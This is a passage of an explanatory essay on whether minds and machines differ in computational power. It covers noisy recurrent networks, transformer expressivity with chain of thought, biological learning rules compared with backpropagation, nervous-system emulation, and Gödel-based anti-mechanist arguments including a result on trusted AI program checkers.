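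Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, has no maximum size, so very large disturbances are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution*, proved that it makes a recurrent network weaker than even a finite automaton. Only the last few symbols of a long input affect the network's answer. It can determine whether a string ends with 0, but it cannot reliably determine whether a string of arbitrary length begins with 0.

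The reason is the rare large disturbances. In Maass and Sontag's proof, each step has at least a small probability c of replacing the state with one that does not depend on the past, so the chance that information survives r steps is at most (1 − c)ʳ. A network that must be right 90% of the time has to accept each string it should accept with at least 90% probability and each string it should reject with at most 10% probability, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. Once (1 − c)ʳ falls below 0.8, symbols more than r steps back can no longer make that difference. This takes 224 steps if c = 0.001 and more than 200 billion if c = 10⁻¹².

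### What this means for a brain

Neurons are noisy. The same stimulus rarely makes a neuron fire at exactly the same times twice, and synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a pulse arrives. If Maass and Orponen's theorem applies to brains, then even infinitely precise synapses would not give a brain non-computable powers, because noise would hide all but the first few digits of their strengths.

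The theorem by Maass and Orponen applies to more than networks with precise weights. It allows almost any rule for passing from one state to the next, including rules that no program could calculate, and the system can still compute no more than a finite automaton. It also covers synapses that change by a fixed law, because their strengths then count as part of the brain's state. But the model assumes that noise affects the whole state and that time passes in separate steps. Someone who believes that the brain contains a non-computable process could reply that noise does not affect that process, but they would need evidence from physics, which the mathematics of neural networks cannot provide.

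The result on Gaussian noise is consistent with people remembering how a sentence began, because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A well-designed system can make c so small that the loss takes longer than the system's lifetime. Electronic circuits are also subject to thermal noise, yet they store files reliably for years.

### What transformers can compute

Current language models are transformers, which have no feedback until they produce output. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. After a fixed number of layers, the model outputs one token.

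A fixed number of layers restricts what a network can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, draw on earlier proofs that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits are much like networks of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons without feedback. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still point to the same limit.

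Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long series of rearrangements probably lies outside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that it does, but nobody has proved it. A finite automaton can track the ball easily by updating its state after each rearrangement, but a transformer that answers at once has the same number of layers for ten rearrangements as for ten million.

Language models get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text acts as feedback. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the added computational power depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

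| Growth in the number of steps | Steps for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more, and no concrete example of a gain |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Also find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

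In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. The token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it entered. The transformer works out what is on a square of the tape by using attention to find the last token that changed that square. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can therefore simulate any Turing machine. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly unusual internal scaling, and the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the length of the text. They warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

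Later work removes some of these idealisations. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that neither the number of weights nor their precision has to grow. Only the context window, the stretch of text the model can attend to, has to grow, and it does so with the memory the task requires rather than with the running time. The proof treats the window as a queue, with new tokens joining at one end and the oldest dropping out at the other. A single transformer of this kind could compute any computable function if its prompt contained a description of the right Turing machine.

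This construction can be slow. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) points out that it may write as many tokens for each step of the Turing machine as there are squares in use on the tape. For a million squares, that is about a million tokens per step, ignoring constant factors. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that a somewhat larger model needs only about the square root or cube root of that number, which is 1,000 or 100 tokens. Passing the internal numbers through the same layers ten times before writing each token would cut the 100 tokens to about 10.

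Repeating layers also helps when a model writes no intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 result that depth growing with the logarithm of the input's length is enough for finite automata and for finding routes through a network. In the cup problem, a model could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand rearrangements would take ten rounds.

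*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces the idealised attention with softmax attention, which real models use. The model's attention weights need a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time. For a trillion steps, that is between 5 and 6, ignoring constant factors.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) appears to contradict the other results. It argues that a transformer with fixed precision cannot be Turing complete, which means it cannot simulate every Turing machine. Transformers mark each token's position with a numerical code, and in a common scheme rounding makes these codes repeat in a very long text, so the model can no longer distinguish distant positions. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions. The 2025 construction only looks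 back by a fixed distance, set in advance for the task, and does not have to distinguish every position from every other. Both results are compatible with the fact that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed window is a finite automaton.

### Finite memory in machines and brains

Every real network has a finite number of states. A language model with 100,000 different tokens and a window of a million tokens has at most about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. If it always picks the most likely next token and nothing else enters the window, it must eventually stop or repeat itself. A laptop also has a finite number of states, but people don't usually call it a finite automaton because the number is too large for that description to be useful. According to Cabessa and Strozecki, Turing suggested in 1948 that large enough networks of simple units could simulate a universal machine with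 limited memory.

Premise 3 is therefore true of networks that can have as much memory as a problem needs, but false of any single network with a fixed amount. Brains have the same limit. A brain has a finite number of neurons, and noise limits how many states each can reliably take, so on its own it cannot match brackets of every possible depth either. Turing's clerk needed an unlimited supply of paper, and a language model that can save and read files can use them in the same way until storage runs out.

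## How the brain's learning compares with learning in artificial networks

Brains find suitable connection strengths within a single lifetime. How they do it bears on premise 4, that people can find the right network with attainable resources, and on premise 2, that the brain's work is computable. If the brain's learning includes a step that no program could carry out, premise 2 is false.

### Credit assignment

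Credit assignment is the problem of working out which synapses caused an error and how each should change. When a beginner at tennis hits the ball into the net, millions of synapses contributed to the stroke, and the miss does not show which caused the error.

Backpropagation solves it by calculating an error for every unit. For an output unit, the error is the actual output minus the desired one. For a unit further back, the algorithm takes each unit that it feeds, multiplies that unit's error by the weight of the connection, and adds the results. (It also multiplies by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function, which is 1 in this example.) If a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and their errors are 1 and 2, then

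error of the hidden unit = 0.8 × 1 + (−0.5) × 2 = −0.2

The minus sign means that the hidden unit should have been slightly more active. Each weight leading into it then changes in proportion to this error and to the activity of the sending unit. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* compares this weight change to the rules that neuroscientists already attribute to synapses. The hard part for a brain is getting the error of −0.2 to the right neuron.

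### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, argued in 1989 that brains were unlikely to use backpropagation. His main reasons still stand. The calculation above reuses the forward weights, 0.8 and −0.5, in the backward pass. A chemical synapse passes signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, each as strong as its forward counterpart and changing with it. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* points out that neuroscientists do not observe this pattern.

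Backpropagation also works in two separate phases. The network first computes its output and stores the activity of every unit, then passes errors back. A brain has to keep seeing and moving while it learns. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) adds that feedback in a living brain strongly alters the activity of the neurons it reaches, whereas errors in an artificial network do not change the stored activities. Finally, errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. A neuron could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but many cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and have little room to slow down.

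Backpropagation and the brain also differ in the results of learning. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) note in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that backpropagation needs many more exposures to a stimulus than a brain does, and that its new learning tends to overwrite the old. All these objections apply only to backpropagation, so they leave open which other algorithm the brain might use, or whether it uses an algorithm at all.

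### Rules that use only local information

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps another to fire. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found lasting strengthening of this kind in rabbits in 1973, after stimulating a pathway into the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

Timing turned out to matter. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire about 60 times at fixed delays. If the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapse became stronger. If it fired shortly afterwards, the synapse became weaker. A common formula for the strengthening is

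change = A × e^(−delay/τ)

where A is the largest possible change and τ is about 20 milliseconds. A delay of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the maximum and a delay of 40 gives 14%.

A synapse can follow such a rule because both cells' activity is available at the synapse. But the rule takes no account of whether the tennis ball went over the net. A chemical signal such as dopamine can help by conveying success or failure to many cells at once. Recordings from dopamine neurons since the 1990s show that their firing tracks the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The neuroscientist Mark Harnett, in MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals we learn* (2026), accepts that this kind of learning works but calls it inefficient, because every neuron receives the same message. A neuron that responded correctly during a bad stroke is corrected along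 with the neurons that caused the error.

Spike-timing rules also cover too short a time to explain much everyday learning, in which causes and consequences are seconds apart. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported a slower rule, behavioural-timescale plasticity. They studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. In mice running on a treadmill, a single long electrical event in a cell's dendrites (its branching input fibres) could turn a silent cell into a place cell. The event strengthened inputs that had been active several seconds before or after it, whether or not they had helped the cell to fire. In 2025 Antoine Madar, Mark Sheffield and colleagues compared models of both rules with recordings of place cells in mice exploring new and familiar surroundings. The slower rule better explained how the cells' preferred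 locations shifted.

This lets the brain learn from one or a few experiences, which gradient descent does badly. The mechanism is also easy to program, because the computer only has to keep a slowly fading record of each input's recent activity and change the weights when the dendritic event occurs.

### Feedback without copied weights

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues found in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that the backward connections don't need to copy the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights.

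A network with one hidden unit shows why this can work. The input is 1, the weight from input to hidden unit is 1, and the weight from hidden unit to output is −0.5. The output is therefore −0.5, while the desired output is 1. The feedback weight is fixed at +1, which has the wrong sign, so at first the feedback makes the hidden unit more active and pushes the output further down. But because the output is too low while the hidden unit is active, each update also raises the output weight, by a tenth of the shortfall times the hidden unit's activity. Over four updates, that weight moves from −0.5 to −0.35, −0.19, −0.03 and 0.12. Once it has the same sign as the feedback weight, the feedback pushes the hidden unit in the right direction.

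The forward weights have adapted to the feedback. But *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (2026) cites numerous studies in which random feedback performs poorly in deeper networks, and reports that good performance depends mostly on the forward and backward weights having the same signs. Lillicrap and colleagues removed one reason to think that brains cannot send errors backwards, though a result about artificial networks cannot show that brains do so.

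### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the mismatch. Song and colleagues argue that these networks learn in the opposite order from backpropagation, through a process they call prospective configuration. Activity changes first, until it fits the observed outcome as well as possible. The weights then change to make that activity easier to produce next time.

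In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose that sight feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds a "sound" neuron and a "smell" neuron, and that all weights and activities start at 1.

When the sound is missing, backpropagation weakens both connections along the path from sight to sound. The first connection also carries the prediction of smell, which therefore gets weaker too.

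In prospective configuration, the network holds the input at 1, the sound at 0 and the smell at 1. The activity h of the hidden neuron then moves to the value that minimises the total mismatch,

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

where the terms are the mismatches with what sight predicts, with the sound and with the smell. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that level the hidden neuron predicts too little smell, so the network strengthens the connection to smell while weakening the other two. Each weight changes in proportion to the mismatch at its far end and the activity at its near end, both of which are available locally. The table compares one update by each method, with step sizes chosen so that the shared first weight falls equally.

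| | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from sight to hidden neuron | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weight from hidden neuron to sound | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Weight from hidden neuron to smell | 1 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Expected sound (should be 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Expected smell (should be 1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues measure interference by the angle between the direction to the target and the direction a network's output moves. The cosine is 1 if the output moves straight toward the target. In this small example it is 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.98 for prospective configuration. In their simulations the gap widened as networks got deeper, and a 15-layer network learned image classification faster with prospective configuration. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had to update after each example, as an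 animal must, or learn several tasks in turn.

Prospective configuration, in which neurons settle into their future activity before any synapse changes, reportedly reproduces results from human and rat experiments on movement, fear and reward that backpropagation does not. This support is indirect, because fitting a model to existing behavioural data is a weaker test than observing that sequence in neurons.

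### Error signals in dendrites

A pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the cortex, receives sensory signals mostly near its cell body and feedback from other areas mostly at the far end of a long dendrite. Several models use this separation to keep errors apart from ordinary signals. In *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits* (2024), neighbouring inhibitory cells learn to predict the feedback and cancel it, so what remains in the dendrite is the error. The error can have either sign: if the prediction is 0.7, feedback of 0.9 leaves +0.2 and feedback of 0.5 leaves −0.2. The neuron can also keep working while it learns.

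The best test so far is *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in February 2026. In an ordinary task, nobody knows what any single neuron contributes, so nobody can tell what its error signal should be. Francioni and colleagues solved this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

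The experimenters measured whether each dendrite responded more or less strongly than activity in the cell body would predict. In all six mice, dendrites in the first group responded relatively strongly while the error was shrinking, and those in the second group did so while it was growing. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike. When the experimenters used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress these dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

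This is strong evidence that neurons receive individual feedback, but it does not show that the cortex runs backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed the rate at which the error was changing, while backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint, and a classifier using them could predict whether an attempt would succeed only 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Francioni and colleagues do not know whether the signals change synapses or only help with the task from moment to moment. The light was on throughout the task, so it could have disturbed performance as well as learning. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026), a study of mice correcting misdirected licks, also treats the exact calculation in these dendrites as unsettled.

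### Neurons are more complicated than units

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked in 2021 how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cortical neuron. They simulated a pyramidal cell in detail, with thousands of synapses spread over its dendrites, and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

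Sutskever argued early on that recognising an object takes about ten neural steps, and so about ten layers. If each step is worth five to eight layers, the same reasoning gives 50 to 80. Needing several layers to imitate a neuron does not make the neuron non-computable, because the cell that the networks imitated was itself a computer program.

Single cells may also store more than connection strengths. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014) studied Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They electrically stimulated one input pathway to a cell and then, after a fixed interval of a few hundred milliseconds at most, a second pathway. After many repetitions, stimulating the first pathway alone made the cell pause its firing, and the timing of the pause matched the interval. The test stimulus contained no information about the interval, and blocking the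 neighbouring inhibitory cells did not abolish the response. The researchers concluded that the timing mechanism lies inside the Purkinje cell, whereas in the standard picture such a delay requires a network of cells.

Animals remember quantities. A desert ant, for example, wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, so it must have kept a running total of distance and direction. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that synaptic strength is poorly suited to storing such numbers, because it blends together how often, how recently and how closely in time events occurred. He thinks neurons write numbers into molecules, possibly RNA, and read them back when needed. Nobody has found a mechanism for this, and most neuroscientists still regard synapses as the main site of memory. If Gallistel is right, artificial networks are a poor model of memory, but the brain is closer to a Turing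 machine than most people suppose, because a Turing machine also stores symbols and reads them back.

Signals also travel outside synapses. Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread between cells and change how whole groups of them respond. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes extensive signalling outside synapses even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The worm's genes code for more than 300 small signalling proteins, and researchers have matched such proteins with receptors in 461 combinations. In an experiment covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found that glia in young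 zebrafish add up evidence that swimming isn't moving the fish forward, and then make it stop trying. A programmer can represent all of these processes with extra variables and slower timescales, but standard artificial networks don't include them.

### Innate structure and the new associationism

Associationism is the view that learning consists of gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's classic 1972 version, each change is proportional to the animal's surprise, which is the gap between what it expected and what happened. If a dog hears a bell before every meal and each meal closes 30% of that gap, its expectation of food rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. This is practically the same rule as gradient descent in a network with one layer.

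By the 1980s many cognitive scientists thought such rules were far too weak to explain language or reasoning. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that AI has largely refuted this objection. Language models learn by predicting the next token, image generators by predicting the noise added to a picture, and game-playing systems by predicting how promising a position is. In each case engineers turned a hard problem into one in which the data supply a correct answer for every guess, then trained the network by gradient descent. One gradual, error-driven rule therefore works in areas that once seemed to need separate mechanisms.

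He concludes only that if AI systems are useful models of human learning, they suggest that such a rule is at its core. He does not claim that they are good models, and he stresses that they rely on designs no associationist foresaw, such as the attention mechanism in transformers. The rule also has practical limits, since deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies.

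Nativists, who hold that much of the mind's structure is innate, can accept Rothschild's argument and reply that it doesn't undermine their main evidence, and he agrees. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey have found that infants treat numbers, objects and other people's actions in distinctive ways from very early on. A common learning rule could operate on top of such built-in expectations. Noam Chomsky and others make the sharper claim that language models would learn languages impossible for humans as readily as real ones, so studying them shows nothing about how children learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on scrambled versions of English, which the models learned less well than ordinary English. Later tests with other languages have given more mixed results, so the objection is weaker than it first seemed but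 has not been refuted.

Because the brain starts with innate structure, its success is weaker evidence for what networks can learn from random weights. That structure does not make the brain's learning uncomputable, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genes must supply rules for growing connections. Since the information in the genes is finite, a program can include all of it.

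### Simulating whole nervous systems

The most direct way to test whether a program can do what a nervous system does is to build the program. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish two standards of success: simulation, which matches the original's outputs by any means, and emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail, much as in Chalmers's argument. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary simulates the writer. If you asked the model about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

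The fruit fly has provided the best results. Researchers have mapped its complete connectome, the wiring diagram of its nervous system at the level of single synapses. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring among 64 types of cell that process visual motion. They used deep learning to set the unmeasured properties of the cells and synapses so that the network could detect motion. They did not train the model to match recordings from flies, yet its cells' behaviour agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

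*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the entire fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. When the researchers activated the taste neurons for sugar or water, the model predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. The review *Connectomes* (2026) notes that a wiring diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so modellers infer this from the likely transmitter and estimate the connection's strength from the number of synapses. Because the model's connections are fixed, it reproduces some of what a fly does but not how it learns.

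In March 2026 a company, Eon Systems, attached this model to a simulated fly body and announced a fly emulation that walks, grooms and feeds. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why that link is critical by building a deliberately absurd model. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs, so realistic movement can come entirely from the trained link. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined later demonstrations in which fly connectomes seemed to play video games. Most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement,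 and he concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

The strongest models of mammalian brains don't use the brain's wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could then predict how neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots, and it needed only a little data to adapt to a new mouse. This is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. It shows that a program can reproduce much of what these neurons do, but it doesn't explain how they do it.

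The worm *C. elegans* should be easy to simulate. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions. The OpenWorm project began building a complete digital worm in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was working on a rival project, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that it is still open. OpenWorm's model can crawl but, unlike real worms, cannot follow a smell or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons send signals to the body but receive none back.

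A shortage of measurements is holding up the work. The wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels and take the remaining values from other species. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

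The human brain is much further off. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104. Storing images of a whole brain at that resolution would take more than 2 billion terabytes. In a 2025 survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave even odds of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125.

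### Whether any known difference is non-computable

The brain is a network that learns partly by changing its connections, and at least some of its neurons seem to receive individual feedback. It also learns from single events, may store information inside cells and spreads chemical signals through its circuits. These features make it a different kind of network from artificial ones, but none of them makes it non-computable. Researchers have written spike-timing rules, feedback alignment, prospective configuration and behavioural-timescale plasticity as equations and run them on ordinary computers.

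That evidence is weaker than it looks, because scientists test theories of learning by simulating them, so a theory that no computer could run would seldom be published. Any finite set of measurements also fits some computable rule, even if the rule is only a table that lists them. The successful predictions are stronger evidence, because a table of old recordings could not have predicted how a mouse's neurons respond to a new kind of image. When a computable model does predict this, the brain process it describes is probably computable too, at least to the accuracy of the measurements.

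Kirkpatrick (2025) draws the opposite conclusion in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*. She argues that computability theory is deliberately narrower than cognition, that neurons do far more than transistors, and that machines able to replicate people would need a new kind of computing. Neurons certainly do more than transistors, but every step of a component's behaviour can still be calculable, however complicated the component is.

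Current evidence does not rule out a process in the brain, perhaps a quantum one, that no program could reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues call it an open, empirical question which biological details an emulation must include, from glia to individual molecules, and nobody has tested a model of any animal's learning against a full record of its nervous system. A model's failure today is poor evidence of a non-computable process, however, because missing data and omitted chemistry are enough to explain it. The worm may eventually allow a fairer test. If biologists had measured its cells, synapses and chemical signals thoroughly, and a model that included all of this still made systematic errors, they would first look for a variable they had missed. A non-computable process would become a serious explanation only after that search had failed repeatedly.

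## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human insight is not computable

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show by logic alone that human thought is not computable. They started from the fact that mathematicians can recognise the truth of certain statements that a given machine cannot prove. Their argument rests on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

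### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the whole numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can list all of a system's theorems by generating every possible proof in turn. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

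Gödel gave every formula a number. In a simplified version of his code, the symbol 0 has the value 1 and the symbol = has the value 2, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. Proofs get numbers in a similar way, so whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is a question of arithmetic that a calculation can settle. Gödel used this method to build, for any such system F, a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

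Gödel's first theorem is that if F is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, F does not prove G. If it did, some number would code the proof, and F could confirm this by calculation and so prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. So F has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. If we assume slightly more than consistency, F cannot prove the negation of G either. Wrigley points out in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that adding G to the axioms does not complete the system, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

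The second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible.

These theorems limit one system at a time. According to Cheng's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of the weaker Peano arithmetic, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. Much of the later dispute concerns the condition in "if F is consistent, then G". A machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can, but to assert G itself, the person also has to accept that F is consistent.

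### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations. He added that both might be true.

The argument concerns an idealised mathematician who never dies, tires or runs out of paper. It assumes that every arithmetical statement she could ever prove is true. If no machine lists exactly these statements, her mind exceeds every machine. If some machine does, Gödel's theorem applies to it, so its Gödel sentence is true but not on the list, and she can never prove it. She can't prove the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false, so the question of whether the sentence is true is absolutely unsolvable for her.

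The idealisation is necessary because every real person produces only finitely many statements, and any finite list is computable. The philosopher David Boyer made this objection to Lucas's argument in 1983. Lucas replied that his argument was about what a living person could still do, not a completed record.

Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine and that no arithmetical question is beyond human reason. But Cheng reports that Gödel admitted he had no convincing argument for either belief. He claimed to have established only that either the mind exceeds every machine or some arithmetical questions are beyond human reason, or both.

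### How Lucas and Penrose went further

Lucas published *Minds, Machines and Gödel* in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes his reasoning, which has these steps.

1. Suppose that some machine has exactly the same ability to prove arithmetical truths as a human mind.
2. The machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so its output corresponds to the theorems of a formal system F.
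3. F is consistent, because the mind is.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence.
5. A person can see that this sentence is true.
6. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.

Lucas offered a method for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind. One truth that the person can see and the machine cannot prove is enough to refute the model, and Lucas did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

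In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) Penrose defended a similar argument based on Turing's work on halting, and he developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). All the programs that take a single number as input can be listed as C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Penrose supposes that a procedure A includes every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. A takes two numbers, q and n, and is assumed to be sound, meaning that it stops only if C_q runs for ever on input n.

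When A receives the same number n twice, its computation depends only on n, so it is the same computation that one of the listed programs, say C_k, performs on n. If n is k, then A working on the pair (k, k) and C_k working on k are the same computation. If that computation stopped, A's soundness would imply that it runs for ever. It therefore runs for ever, and A never reports that it does. A mathematician who knows that A is sound can use this argument to prove that the computation runs for ever, so A does not include every method that mathematicians have.

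Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm". This leaves open that they might use an algorithm that is unsound, or one that is sound although nobody can know this. Penrose found neither possibility believable, but most of his critics defend one of them.

### A program that a trusted AI cannot certify

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) applies the same logic to an AI that checks programs. The AI reads a program and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". In the simplest case, the AI always finishes and gives the same answer each time for the same program. The test program gives the AI its own code to check. It then loops forever if the answer is "always halts" and stops at once otherwise.

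| The AI's answer about the program | What the program then does | Whether the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Always halts" | Loops for ever | Yes |
| "Does not always halt" | Stops | Yes |
| "Don't know" | Stops | No |

An AI that is never wrong must answer "don't know", and then the program halts. Someone who assumes the AI is never wrong can use the table to prove that the program halts. Without this assumption the proof fails, because the AI might answer "always halts" and send the program into its loop.

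In this simple case, a doubter could also run the program and watch it stop. In the full version, running the program can't show that it always halts, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. The test program takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of the AI's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the test program runs P on the same two inputs and then alters the output. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI is never wrong, any P it has certified will halt, so the test program halts on every input. But the AI cannot certify the test program. If it did, someone could give the test program its own text and the genuine record of that verdict, and its output would have to differ from itself. A person can conclude that the test program always halts only by assuming that the AI is never wrong.

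In a related result, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that, for any number of steps T, stops if the AI judges that the program will not halt within T steps, and otherwise loops for ever. If the AI gave this verdict well before the deadline, the program would halt in time and the verdict would be wrong. To avoid this error, the AI must use almost all of the T steps or abstain. Even if T is a trillion, a person who trusts the AI needs only a few lines to prove that the program does not halt within T steps, because if it did, the AI's verdict would have been wrong.

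One paper concludes that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and at human level all at once. "Accurate" means never wrong when it answers, "trusted" means that some people assume it to be accurate, and "human level" means able to solve every problem for which a person has a provable solution. This definition of human level is very demanding, because a system fails it if it leaves even one such problem unsolved. The paper also says explicitly that it does not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general.

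The person has an advantage here because they are reasoning about another system, not because they are human. A second AI that started from the premise "the first AI is never wrong" could write out the same proof. If the first AI adopted that premise about itself, it would conclude that the program halts, give that answer and be wrong.

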